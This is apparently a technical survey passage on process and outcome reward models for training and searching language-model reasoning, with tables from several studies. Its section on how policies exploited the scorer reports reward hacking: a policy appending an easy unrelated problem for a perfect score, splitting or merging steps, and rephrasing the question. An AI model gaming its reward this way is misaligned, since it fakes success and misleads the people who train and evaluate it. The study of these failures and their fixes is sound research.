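A baseline changes the noise in a policy's updates but not their average, so a policy trained with a critic still learns to maximise its success rate. A developer can also use a scorer to pay the policy for each step it writes. Training then maximises

E[R + α Σₜ rₜ]

where rₜ is the score of step t and α is the weight on the step scores. If the policy finds a way to raise the scores without solving more problems, training will reinforce it. A single run can use both methods. In Setlur and colleagues' experiments, a critic supplied the baseline and a separate scorer supplied part of the reward.

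Step rewards are attractive because, like a good critic, they can divide the credit within a trace. If a trace fails at step 40, they could still reinforce the 39 sound steps before it. Zheng and colleagues cite an early example, *Math-Shepherd*, which used its step scores as rewards for PPO. The first results were modest, and Setlur and colleagues put the gain from automatically labelled PRMs over ORMs at only 1–2%.

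### Ways to combine the scores

The simplest way to turn step scores into a reward for the whole trace is to add them up. The table compares four ways to compute that reward from scores or values, assuming that the scorer gives 0.9 to every sound step and 0.1 to every faulty one, and that the policy solves the problem 60% of the time.

| Trace | Answer | Sum of scores | Average score | Lowest score | Sum of advantages |
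|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 sound steps | Right | 3.6 | 0.90 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| 4 sound steps and 6 of filler | Right | 9.0 | 0.90 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| 3 sound steps and an error | Wrong | 2.8 | 0.70 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| 9 sound steps and an error | Wrong | 8.2 | 0.82 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| 3 sound steps and a slip, which the last step repairs | Right | 2.8 | 0.70 | 0.1 | +0.4 |

Summing the step scores gives the long wrong trace more than twice the reward of the short right one. Adding a bonus of 1 for the right answer would still leave the wrong trace with the higher reward, so the policy learns to pad. Averaging the scores removes the reward for padding a flawless solution, but padding still helps a flawed one because filler reduces the error's weight in the average.

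*Stop Summation* (2025) uses the lowest score instead. Its method, PURE, trains the policy to maximise

E[min(r₁, …, rₙ)]

so the worst step alone determines the value of the whole response. Extra steps can never raise a minimum. The idea comes from the way search programs often rank finished traces by their worst step. It suits scores that measure correctness, but it gives the repaired slip in the last row as little credit as an error that ruins the answer. A policy trained this way might therefore learn to avoid risky attempts that it could have corrected.

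Padding a solution with extra steps cannot raise the sum of its advantages, because this sum depends only on the starting value and the final answer. Rewarding advantages can therefore help only by changing how credit is divided among the steps.

### Rewarding progress under another policy

Setlur and colleagues designed their reward around this division of credit. For each step, the policy's update uses

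V_π(after) + α × [V_μ(after) − V_μ(before)]

where π is the policy in training and μ is the prover, the separate policy under which they measure progress. Each step gets credit for its own progress but not for the progress of later steps. If it also got credit for those, the terms would add up to R minus V_μ(before), which is just the outcome reward with a baseline.

Using the policy as its own prover would also add nothing. The bracket would equal V_π(after) minus a baseline, so the update would be larger but point in the same direction as before. A useful prover has to distinguish between steps that the policy's own success rate barely separates.

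One way to get such a prover is to give the policy several attempts. If it succeeds with probability p after a certain step, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Suppose p is 0.10 after one candidate step and 0.20 after another:

| Attempts (K) | Success after the weaker step | Success after the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
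| 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 0.999 | 0.03 |

The difference is two and a half times as large with four attempts as with one, but it almost disappears with 32 because the prover nearly always succeeds. In search experiments with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy, a prover with four attempts worked better than provers with two or 32.

Setlur and colleagues also proved a lower bound on how much one update improves the policy, in a simplified setting with exact values. The bound rises with the variance of the prover's advantages across the steps the policy might take, and falls if the prover and the policy rank those steps in opposite orders. A prover can meet both conditions without being stronger than the policy. In search with a 27-billion-parameter policy, a 9-billion-parameter prover helped more than the 27-billion-parameter model did as prover. In reinforcement learning, a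 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both the 2- and 9-billion-parameter policies, even though both policies overtook it within a few updates.

The choice between value and advantage also mattered. When the reward was the value under a strong prover, the policies learned to do nothing but rephrase the question. A strong prover can solve the problem from any restatement of it, so every restatement earned a high reward, even though its advantage is close to zero.

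The same combined score guided a beam search on MATH problems. The search matched the accuracy of best-of-128 with an ORM but used only a tenth of the compute for the two smaller policies and a fifth for the largest. The saving for the smaller policies is larger than the paper's headline range of 1.5 to 5 times. In training, the step rewards raised the 2-billion-parameter policy's accuracy by 11% and the 9-billion-parameter policy's by 15%, in both cases over 7% more than outcome rewards alone did.

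The reported five- to sixfold reduction in training samples does not account for the compute needed to build the scorer. For each policy, Setlur and colleagues labelled more than 300,000 prefixes with 20 rollouts each, or about 6 million partial solutions. The reinforcement learning run for the smaller policy used 10,000 updates with a batch size of 32, or about 320,000 solutions. The scorer therefore saves compute overall only if developers can reuse it for many training runs. The solutions were also short, with a limit of 512 tokens.

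Setlur and colleagues have good evidence that step rewards helped the policy explore. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the 2-billion-parameter policy trained with step rewards was more likely to find a right answer than the model from before reinforcement learning, while the policy trained on outcomes alone was less likely to. Outcome training had probably made the policy's attempts too similar, while step rewards preserved useful steps even when they appeared in failed attempts.

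### DeepSeek's three objections

Three months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO mainly on whether its final answers were right. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, listed PRMs among their unsuccessful attempts. Two of the core contributors, Peiyi Wang and Zhihong Shao, had earlier helped create *Math-Shepherd*, so the team knew the method well. They gave three reasons for abandoning it:

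- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelling does not scale.
- A learned reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the policy exploits the scorer's errors. Retraining the scorer takes extra compute and complicates the process.

Guo and colleagues accepted that PRMs can rank finished answers and guide search, but found that their benefit in large-scale training was small relative to the computation they required. They gave no measurements, and they cautioned that their failure did not show that the approach cannot work.

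Later work avoids the first problem when the score measures value. Value-Guided Search rates blocks of 4,096 tokens, and the critic in SAO rates every token, because the chance of success can be estimated at any point in a text. A correctness score must still apply to a distinct claim. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) solved this by fine-tuning their policy on 113,000 solutions with a tag around each step. The scorer could then find the steps, but the policy now controlled where each one began and ended.

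The objection about labels has weakened the most, at least in mathematics. Rahman and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model check each solution 16 times, without the reference answer, and took a majority vote on every step. The votes matched their hand labels on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check. A 14-billion-parameter scorer reached 67.5 on ProcessBench when trained on the voted labels, and 66.4 when trained on labels from a checker that could see the reference answer. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the answer misled the checker, which tended to approve flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly.

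### How policies exploited the scorer

The same experiments largely confirmed the prediction of reward hacking. Rahman and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using rewards from the 14-billion-parameter scorer. In the basic version, the scorer checked each step and then gave a yes-or-no verdict on the solution, and the reward depended only on that verdict.

Within 50 to 100 updates, the policy was earning a perfect reward, but its test accuracy had fallen to nearly zero. It had learned to attempt the assigned problem, then add a different, easy problem and solve that one correctly. In one example, the policy had to calculate how many minutes a walk would take. It answered 2.5 instead of 204, then multiplied a small matrix by −½, and the scorer gave the response a perfect score.

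This exploit does not depend on step scores. A scorer that judged only the final answer also failed, although it lasted about 400 updates. The weakness comes from using any learned scorer without restricting what the policy can submit to it.

Other exploits did come from paying for steps. One version of the reward was

0.4 × (share of steps marked correct) + 0.6 × verdict

The policy responded by splitting simple work into more steps. It solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps after 80 updates and in 39 steps after 270, with separate steps for stating that a number was in base b and for simplifying 1 × b + 7. If the scorer marks two steps wrong in each version, the longer solution's reward is only about 0.02 higher. But GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group, so when all 16 solutions to a problem get the same verdict and only the step term differs, even a tiny difference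 can produce a large advantage.

A second version kept a token's advantage only if the verdict on its step agreed with the direction of the update. It reinforced correct steps in approved solutions, discouraged faulty steps in rejected ones, and ignored the rest. The number of steps again kept growing. The scorer found few errors in very long solutions, so the rule had little to filter.

A third version, from an earlier system called RL Tango, gave each step +1 or −1 divided by the number of steps. A correct step in a 20-step solution earned 0.05, while a single large step could earn 1, so the policy learned to put its entire solution inside one pair of step tags. The scorer still divided the text into parts, but it usually marked the first part correct, which was enough to earn the full step reward.

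### What the constraints achieved

Strict rules stopped the policy from appending problems. A response received a reward only if it had exactly one answer section, exactly one boxed result, and no text after the answer. Rahman and colleagues also used penalties on the number of steps to control splitting and merging, but they do not give a formula.

Training on the verdict alone was stable with the format rules in place. The table shows average accuracy over six sets of mathematics problems, with one answer per problem.

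| Training reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned starting policy) | 34.5 |
| Match with the reference answer | 43.9 |
| Verdict after a correct-or-incorrect label for each step | 44.1 |
| Verdict after a written check of each step | 47.4 |

The learned judge with written checks beat the reference answers by 3.5 points. It was ahead on all six sets, whether measured on one answer per problem or on the average of 16. Reward hacking can therefore be avoided in a run of this length, although several designs failed before one set of rules worked.

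However, the 47.4% result is not evidence for rewarding individual steps, because every token in a solution got the same advantage and the steps figured only in the judge's written reasoning. The evidence for step-level credit is that the version that kept advantages only where they agreed with the step verdicts reached 44.0% on a smaller group of three tests, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone. The version that rewarded the share of correct steps did worst of the four designs.

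The gain also required much more compute than comparing answers with a reference, which takes almost none. The judge has twice as many parameters as the policy, so if its checks are as long as the solutions, writing them takes twice as much compute as generating the solutions. The judge had also learned from a model more than four times the policy's size, so some of the improvement may come from that model's knowledge of mathematics. The method makes the most sense for problems with no reference answer.

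### Step rewards derived from outcomes

DeepSeek's complaint about retraining has a different answer in PRIME, a method from *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), by Cui, Yuan and colleagues. Its scorer is a language model that learns from final answers and keeps learning as the policy changes. It needs no step labels, because the reward for each token comes from comparing the scorer with a frozen reference model:

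rₜ = β × log [scorer's probability for the token / reference model's probability]

The scorer predicts a trace's outcome by summing its token rewards, and training raises this sum for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones. If a token appears mostly in successful traces, the scorer learns to give it a higher probability than the reference model does, so its reward is positive. For example, if the scorer gives the token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the reward is β log 2.

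Continually training the scorer makes it harder for the policy to exploit a fixed error in the scores, because new failures lower the scores of the tokens that led to them. But this requires reference answers throughout training, and the scorer can still reward a faulty step that often precedes a right answer.

Rahman and colleagues list PRIME at 43.6% on their six test sets, close to the 43.9% they got by training on reference answers. The PRIME figure comes from its developers' separate experiments, so the small difference is weak evidence about whether the token rewards helped.

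### Small models and exact step checks

A program can sometimes check steps without a learned scorer, which removes the scorer's errors from the comparison between step and outcome rewards. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) used GRPO to train a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K with step rewards, outcome rewards and three mixtures of the two. Their program set the step reward to the share of the model's calculations that matched the reference solution, and they penalized the model when it wrote more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference.

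| Reward | Reported accuracy (%) | Logically valid traces (%) | Difference from reference length (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 33.1 | 56 | 3.0 |
| Outcome only | 53.8 | 40 | 3.6 |
| 90% step, 10% outcome | 61.1 | 60 | 3.5 |
| Step only | 63.7 | 22 | 6.5 |

The accuracy figures cover 1,319 test problems, and the last two columns cover a sample of 45. Training on step rewards alone gave the highest reported accuracy, but also the longest chains and the fewest valid ones. The chains often contained contradictions or repeated steps, despite the length penalty. Adding a small outcome reward kept most of the accuracy and made the reasoning much better. An even mixture reached 57.4% accuracy, while a mixture with only 10% step reward reached 49.3%, below outcome reward alone.

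The comparison with the untrained model exaggerates the benefit of training, because that model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The ten-point lead over outcome rewards is weak evidence that step rewards produce more right answers, because Palandye and colleagues took their accuracy figures from a measure that their training software labels as the mean reward. For the step-only run, that could be the share of matching steps rather than right answers. The reported 63.73% is not a whole number of the 1,319 problems, whereas 53.75% is 709 of them and 33.13% is 437. In the smaller sample, 64% of the step-only model's steps matched the reference, compared with 77% for the model trained on outcomes.

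### No gain on deductive tasks

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) found no step reward that worked on two artificial tasks. In one, the model had to work out the price of a dish from a chain of price comparisons. In the other, it had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a set of if-then rules. Half of the problems had a missing or altered link, and for these the right response was to say that no conclusion followed.

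Liu and colleagues divided the reasoning by sentences, line breaks and explicit tags. They took rewards from a language model acting as judge, from rules that matched intermediate values, and from measures of the policy's uncertainty. They also rewarded the reasoning and the answer separately or in weighted combinations. None of these designs gave a useful training signal for any of three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. They give no figures for these attempts, so we can't tell whether any came close to working.

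Outcome rewards failed on the price task too. All three models learned to answer "Unknown" every time, which is correct for exactly half of the problems. GRPO gets no training signal when every solution in a group earns the same reward. Partial credit for correct steps should help here, so the failure of step rewards on this task is stronger evidence than a failure on a task the models could already learn. On the logic task, outcome rewards alone brought the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 78%.

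Adding a complete correct solution to each group worked much better. The same model then reached 99% on the price task and 86% on the logic task. Examples of successful reasoning seem to have helped the models more than scores for their own failed attempts. Liu and colleagues also found that any plausible step reward was specific to one task, since a rule for checking prices cannot check a chain of implications.

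## Transfer to other subjects

A learned scorer might work better on new subjects than a hand-written rule, because the language model it is built on has already learned some law, biology and programming. But nearly all the scorers described so far were trained on mathematics, where answers are easy to check and solutions divide naturally into steps. If they work only on mathematics, using them for search and early stopping will save computation only there.

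### Early tests

Lightman and colleagues ran a small test of this in 2023 with their PRM and ORM, which were trained on MATH problems. Each chose from 100 solutions to every question in a set of Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American school pupils take in university-level subjects, and two mathematics competitions, the AMC10 and AMC12. The exams were newer than the underlying model's training text, so the model could not have memorised the questions.

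| Exam | Questions | Majority voting (%) | ORM (%) | PRM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 86.7 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2 | 77.8 | 86.7 |
| AMC10 and AMC12 | 84 | 32.8 | 49.1 | 53.2 |
| All | 234 | 61.3 | 63.8 | 72.9 |

The PRM scored highest on every exam. Its total lead over majority voting was about 27 questions, but 17 of these were AMC problems, which are similar to the competition problems in its training data. In chemistry and physics combined, the lead was seven questions out of 105. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams.

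*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) found no such steady advantage. It compared an ORM with a PRM that had step labels for mathematics but only outcome labels for everything else, using each to pick the best of 64 responses. The PRM did better on MATH problems at every size. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the PRM with 9 billion parameters did better than the ORM and the one with 32 billion did worse. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the smaller PRM did worse and the larger one did better. If step labels in mathematics taught a general skill, a larger scorer should not lose the advantage on one test while gaining it on another, so these reversals look more like noise than an effect of size. Because of these results, Hou, Du and colleagues used only ORMs as training rewards.

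### Mathematics scorers on fourteen subjects

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *VersaPRM*, using MMLU-Pro, a set of university-level multiple-choice questions. They took up to 150 questions from each of 14 subjects and had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write the solutions. For each scorer, they took a vote among 16 solutions per question, weighting each solution by its lowest step score.

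The table shows how many percentage points each scorer added to majority voting. The Qwen and Llama PRMs were trained on PRM800K. VersaPRM is the Llama PRM after further training on all 14 subjects, so the difference between the last two columns is the effect of that training.

| Subject | Majority voting (%) | *Math-Shepherd* PRM | Qwen PRM | Llama PRM | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4 | +1.7 | +4.8 | +3.0 | +6.5 |
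| Physics | 58.5 | +3.3 | +2.9 | +2.9 | +6.3 |
| Chemistry | 58.7 | +1.5 | +2.0 | +1.8 | +7.5 |
| Engineering | 51.7 | −0.6 | +1.5 | +0.6 | +3.6 |
| Computer science | 55.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +2.8 |
| Business | 61.3 | +0.9 | +1.7 | +1.3 | +3.2 |
| Economics | 62.0 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +2.3 |
| Biology | 75.4 | 0.0 | +0.3 | +1.0 | +4.6 |
| Health | 63.4 | +0.6 | +0.1 | +1.1 | +2.1 |
| Psychology | 61.6 | −0.1 | +0.7 | +0.3 | +2.9 |
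| Law | 35.9 | +1.3 | +0.4 | +1.0 | +7.9 |
| History | 49.2 | +0.7 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +1.5 |
| Philosophy | 44.8 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +4.3 |
| Other | 55.5 | −0.1 | +0.5 | +1.5 | +3.5 |
| All | 57.2 | +0.5 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +4.1 |

The mathematics scorers helped in mathematics, physics and chemistry. In other subjects, they mostly added less than one point, or about one question per subject. Weighted voting also hides how uninformative their scores were, because it becomes ordinary majority voting when the weights carry no information. When the same scorers had to pick a single trace, they did no better than majority voting outside mathematics.

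To train VersaPRM, Zeng and colleagues collected 84,000 solutions to 5,750 other MMLU-Pro questions and used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to label the first bad step in each. They gave the model the correct answer and a definition of a bad step. The researchers checked 90 solutions by hand and agreed with the model on 83% of those it had labeled as having no bad steps and 70% of those it had labeled as having one. When they removed the answer and the definition, agreement on the first group fell to 7%.

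VersaPRM's gains don't show that a scorer transfers to subjects it has never seen, because it trained on all 14 subjects and on solutions by the same policy. It might have learned only the format of the questions. To test this, Zeng and colleagues trained one scorer on just the mathematics questions and another on a random sample of the same size from all subjects. The second did better, and slightly better even in mathematics, so the variety of subjects mattered. The underlying model's knowledge also seems to matter. A version that started from a specialised Qwen mathematics model gained less from the same training, which the researchers attribute to that model's weaker general knowledge.

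### Four kinds of scorer compared

VersaPRM scores steps, but its experiments leave open whether scoring steps is the best approach in these subjects. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, used the same questions and labels to compare four kinds of scorer. Two are discriminative, meaning that they only return a number, and two are generative:

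- The discriminative ORM gives one score to a finished trace.
- The discriminative PRM scores every step, and the lowest score counts for the whole trace.
- The generative ORM checks the whole trace in writing and then answers whether the final answer is right.
- The generative PRM gives a written verdict on each step, stops at the first error, and then answers whether the solution is right.

Lee and colleagues trained both generative scorers on checks generated by QwQ-32B. They kept a check for the ORM if its verdict matched the final-answer label, and for the PRM only if its step verdicts matched the labels of every step up to the first error. At test time, each generative scorer generated 10 checks per trace, or 16 in mathematics, and averaged the probability of "Yes" across them.

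All four scorers were first trained on PRM800K and tested on GSM8K and MATH problems. The discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, whose smaller version did worse than majority voting. Both generative scorers beat the discriminative ones, and the generative ORM did slightly better than the generative PRM. In mathematics, scoring steps therefore helped only when the scorer did not write out its checks.

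This test may also have been unfair to the ORMs. Lightman and colleagues had avoided training their own ORM on PRM800K alone because most of the solutions in that dataset are wrong. Lee and colleagues also counted a training solution as right only if all its steps were right, so their mathematics ORMs did not learn purely from final answers.

For the 14 subjects, all four scorers used the same 14-billion-parameter base model and were trained on the VersaPRM data. The table shows best-of-16 accuracy for five policies.

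| Policy | Majority voting (%) | Discriminative ORM (%) | Discriminative PRM (%) | Generative ORM (%) | Generative PRM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |

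The discriminative PRM no longer outperformed the ORM, and the generative ORM led every other scorer by two to five points. The pattern was the same with two smaller base models. Lee and colleagues call the generative PRM uncompetitive, which is fair when there are few traces to choose from. With four traces from the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, it reached 58.9%, compared with 61.2% for the discriminative PRM. With 16 traces, it was within a point of the discriminative PRM for three policies and ahead of it for the other two.

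They also tested the scorers on exams outside MMLU-Pro. The generative ORM did best on GPQA-Diamond. On MedQA, a medical exam, and LEXam, a law exam, both generative scorers clearly beat the discriminative ones. Health and law were among the training subjects, so the MedQA and LEXam results show transfer to new exams more than to new fields.

### What the gains cost

Generating a trace with an 8-billion-parameter policy and scoring it with a 14-billion-parameter model takes roughly 2.75 times the compute of generating it alone. By this estimate, choosing between two traces from the Llama policy with the discriminative ORM reached 57.3% accuracy with the compute of 5.5 unscored traces. Majority voting needed 16 traces to reach 57.5%, so the scorer cut compute by nearly two-thirds. The comparison doesn't include a 14-billion-parameter model answering the questions itself, which might do better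 still.

The mathematics PRMs saved no compute compared with taking more votes. In the VersaPRM test, the Qwen and Llama PRMs added an average of one point, and each is about as large as the policy, so scoring doubled the compute. In experiments by Lee and colleagues with the same policy, doubling the votes from 8 to 16 added 1.3 points.

The generative ORM is accurate but slow. It took 0.057 seconds per trace, more than 100 times as long as the discriminative scorers. If each of its ten checks is as long as the trace, a checked trace takes about 20 times as much compute as an unchecked one. Choosing between two traces would then take as much compute as 40 votes and give 58.1% accuracy, which voting could probably match. Choosing among four would take as much compute as 80 votes and give 63.8%, which voting probably couldn't reach, since each doubling of the votes was already adding less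 accuracy. The generative ORM therefore looks useful for exceeding the accuracy that voting can reach, as in the experiments by Singhi and colleagues, but not for saving compute at lower accuracy.

Both outcome reward models (ORMs) were trained only on complete traces. Their results support using them to rank finished answers, but don't show that either could be used to guide a search or choose which partial traces to drop.

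### Why step scores lost their lead

Lee and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a PRM's errors accumulate over a long trace. If a PRM wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps at random, a sound five-step trace passes every check 90% of the time, but a sound 30-step trace does so only 55% of the time. The second is that long traces are more likely to contain a mistake that the policy later corrects, and a PRM that stops at the first error gives no credit for the correction.

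They prove a version of this for PRMs that multiply their step scores. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the error in the logarithm of the trace's score is the sum of the errors at each step. Its expected square is at least

(σ² − 2kρ) × T

where T is the number of steps and σ² is the minimum average variance of the step errors. Errors more than k steps apart are unrelated, and ρ limits how far closer ones can cancel. As long as σ² is larger than 2kρ, the bound grows with every step.

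Their bound for ORMs does not depend on T, but only because they assume the variance of an ORM's error stays below a fixed limit for traces of any length. Long traces could well be harder for an ORM to judge too. The theorem explains how a PRM's errors build up, but it doesn't prove that an ORM avoids the problem.

The experimental evidence is mixed. When the scorers accepted or rejected single traces, both PRMs fell further behind the ORMs as traces got longer. This test used a fixed cutoff of 0.5, which penalises any score that drifts downwards with length, whereas best-of-N only compares traces for the same question. For best-of-N, the researchers correlated the average trace length in each subject with the gain over majority voting. The correlation was −0.61 for the generative PRM and −0.06 for the discriminative one, compared with 0.40 and 0.32 for the corresponding ORMs. With only 14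 subjects, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.53 to be distinguishable from chance, and only the generative PRM's is. Length may therefore explain the generative PRM's weakness, but it probably doesn't explain why the discriminative PRM lost its lead.

The second explanation is noisy labels. A program can check a multiple-choice answer exactly, but the step labels came from a language model that was right about three-quarters of the time. When Lee and colleagues randomly flipped step labels in PRM800K, the discriminative PRM got much worse and the generative PRM was less affected. They also used a newer model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to replace about 60% of the MMLU-Pro step labels, which raised the discriminative PRM from 65.6% to 66.6%. The discriminative ORM scored 65.4% in the same test. Better labels may therefore restore part of the PRM's lead.

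The labels may also have contained little information beyond the outcome. The judge had instructions to fault any step that contradicted the correct answer, so nearly every trace with a wrong answer would have at least one step labeled bad. A PRM trained on such labels could learn much the same thing as an ORM.

The generative PRM also had a problem with its training data. The filter kept a trace only if its checks matched the label of every step, which is harder for long traces. Only 28% of the traces passed (13.5% in engineering), compared with 51% for the generative ORM. The training traces were therefore much shorter than the test traces, and the generative PRM gained least in the subjects with the largest mismatch. But when the researchers relaxed the filter, the mismatch shrank by a third and accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%, still far below the generative ORM's 70.0%. The mismatch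 therefore can't be the main cause of the gap unless the remaining two-thirds of it accounts for nearly all of the gap.

### A generative PRM that transferred from mathematics

Khalifa and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about generative PRMs. ThinkPRM was trained on 1,000 written checks of mathematical solutions. It beat a discriminative PRM, trained from the same base model on all of PRM800K, by 8% on physics questions from GPQA-Diamond and by 4.5% on LiveCodeBench. Neither scorer was trained on physics or programming, so these results test transfer.

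The lead is also small. It was about seven of 86 questions on the physics test and nine of 200 problems on LiveCodeBench. The physics lead was measured with 32 traces per question, a number at which the discriminative PRM's accuracy had just dropped sharply.

These results are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues, mainly because the studies made different comparisons. Khalifa and colleagues did not test a generative ORM, the scorer that beat the generative PRM across the 14 subjects. Their discriminative PRM was trained only on mathematics, while the one that was competitive in the later study was trained on every subject in the test. The labels also differed, since ThinkPRM's checks had to agree with step labels from humans instead of a model.

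The two studies agree where they overlap. A discriminative scorer has to learn from labels what a bad legal argument looks like, while a generative one can draw on the legal knowledge in its base model. When Lee and colleagues trained separate scorers on one subject each, the discriminative ones lost much of their accuracy and the generative ones lost little. The results on the medical and law exams also fit this explanation.

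The studies differ more on the value of step labels. Khalifa and colleagues also trained a scorer on checks that they selected by the final verdict alone. It guided beam search on MATH problems much less well than a scorer trained on checks that matched the step labels, even though it had almost twice as many training examples. Beam search scores unfinished solutions, so locating an error exactly matters more there than in best-of-N.

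### Judging coherence instead of correctness

*ContextPRM* (2025) tries to improve transfer by having the scorer judge whether each step follows from the previous one, rather than whether it is true. This judgement should depend less on the subject. The scorer sees only the question, the previous step and the current step. When GPT-4o-mini relabelled the VersaPRM solutions by this standard, it found an error in 25% of those previously labelled error-free, and an earlier first error in 57% of the rest.

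In the nine subjects furthest from mathematics, the new scorer improved on majority voting by 6.5 points, compared with 2.2 for VersaPRM and 0.5 for mathematics scorers. The size of its lead over VersaPRM depends on which figure is used, because Zeng and colleagues reported a 3.3-point gain for VersaPRM on the same subjects with 16 traces. The new labels and the new input format each added about one point to VersaPRM's result when used alone, and 4.3 points when used together. In mathematics, the new scorer did 2.2% worse than VersaPRM.

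Coherence probably does not explain the gain. The labelling rules still count a factual error as a bad step, and one of the paper's examples of success is catching a factual error. A solution claimed that the body needs biotin to break down fatty acids, when the correct answer was riboflavin. *ContextPRM* reports that its model scored the false step 0.01, while VersaPRM scored it 0.98. The claim followed smoothly from the previous step, so rejecting it required some knowledge of biochemistry.

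Another possible cause is that the new method labels every step after the first error as bad. The last step of a wrong solution is often just "The answer is (I)", and the scorer's input contains little else besides the question, so it may have learned to recognise wrong answers directly. That would make it partly an ORM, the type of scorer that Lee and colleagues found to work well on these questions.

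The best evidence for transfer comes from versions trained on a single subject and tested on all of them. Training on psychology added an average of 3.6 points to majority voting, philosophy 3.4 and health 2.9, while physics added 1.7 and history 1.2. *ContextPRM* attributes these differences to how much logic each subject involves, but it is hard to see why psychology would involve more than physics. The paper also suggests that the scorer learned more from subjects unlike mathematics because it had already trained on the mathematics data in PRM800K. This explanation fits the physics result better. History had the fewest training questions, 81 compared with about 500 for physics and psychology.

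### Scorers trained for one new field

Developers can also train a new scorer for each field, as with AgentPRM for web tasks and PRO-Step for document search, but each new field needs its own labels. Their results show that the training methods work in other fields, but don't show whether a trained scorer does.

Scoring a partial program requires deciding what counts as a step. If each line is a step, a program can have hundreds of them, and a single line often means little by itself. *FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) instead prompts the policy to divide its program into functions, with the main function first and a short description at the top of each. The scorer then treats each function as a step. For example, a program that finds the median of two lists might have one function for the overall strategy and two more for the details.

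Programming also offers a way to correct noisy labels, because unit tests reliably show whether a finished program works. Zhang, Qin and colleagues label each partial program with a value estimated from rollouts and attach an adjustable correction to each label. They update the scorer once using the corrected labels, then measure its error on finished programs with known test results. They then change the corrections in the direction that would have reduced that error, and repeat. The corrections improve the labels only to the extent that judging partial programs requires the same skill as judging finished ones.

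The table shows results on 131 recent LiveCodeBench problems, with OpenAI's o4-mini as the policy and eight candidate programs per problem. Self-certainty picks the program for which the policy's confidence was highest. Skywork-PRM treats lines of code as steps.

| Method | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Single program | 77.1 |
| Self-certainty | 77.3 |
| Skywork-PRM | 78.1 |
| ORM | 79.4 |
| FunPRM | 80.9 |

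FunPRM solved two more problems than the ORM, which is weak evidence that scoring individual functions works better than scoring the whole program. It solved five more than a single generated program did, but required eight times as much generation, plus compute for the scorer. Majority voting is not an option in programming because two correct programs rarely match word for word. There are therefore fewer alternatives to a scorer than in subjects with short answers.

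## Transfer to other models and longer reasoning

A scorer can also fail on the kind of mathematics problem it was trained on if a different model writes the solutions. Models lay out their reasoning differently, so the text may differ from the scorer's training data. For a value model, the correct score also changes, because value depends on the policy that continues the prefix.

### One prefix with two values

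Suppose a solution to a geometry problem starts by placing the figure on coordinate axes, which leaves a page of algebra. A weak policy completes the algebra correctly 20% of the time and a strong policy 90% of the time. The correct value of the prefix is therefore 0.2 for the weak policy and 0.9 for the strong one.

Using one policy's values for the other leads to bad decisions. A program that uses the weak policy's values while running the strong policy might abandon the prefix, even though the strong policy would nearly always succeed from it. If the program uses the strong policy's values while running the weak one, the formula for a 99% chance of success gives two attempts, but the weak policy needs 21 and has only a 36% chance of succeeding in two.

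Search needs only the ranking of prefixes, but the ranking can also change from one policy to another. Suppose another solution starts by listing cases, which is slow but simple, and this prefix is worth 0.5 to the weak policy and 0.7 to the strong one. Listing cases is then the better opening for the weak policy, and a value model trained on that policy's rollouts would steer the strong policy towards it, even though the strong policy should use coordinates.

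Yang and colleagues measured how much labels depend on the model that writes the rollouts. They took 1,000 solutions by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and had both that model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model complete them from every step. The two sets of hard labels agreed on 79% of steps, and agreement was lower in longer solutions. Some of the disagreement is sampling noise, which would also appear between two sets of rollouts from the same model.

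They also trained two PRMs on the same Qwen solutions, one with labels from Qwen's rollouts and one with a judge's verdicts on correctness. When choosing among 64 Qwen solutions to each MATH problem, the PRM trained on the judge's labels reached 78.6% accuracy and the one trained on rollout labels reached 76.0%. With Llama's solutions, they reached 51.8% and 43.6%. The larger gap for Llama suggests that correctness transfers between policies better than value does, although a weaker policy such as Llama also leaves more room for a good scorer to help.

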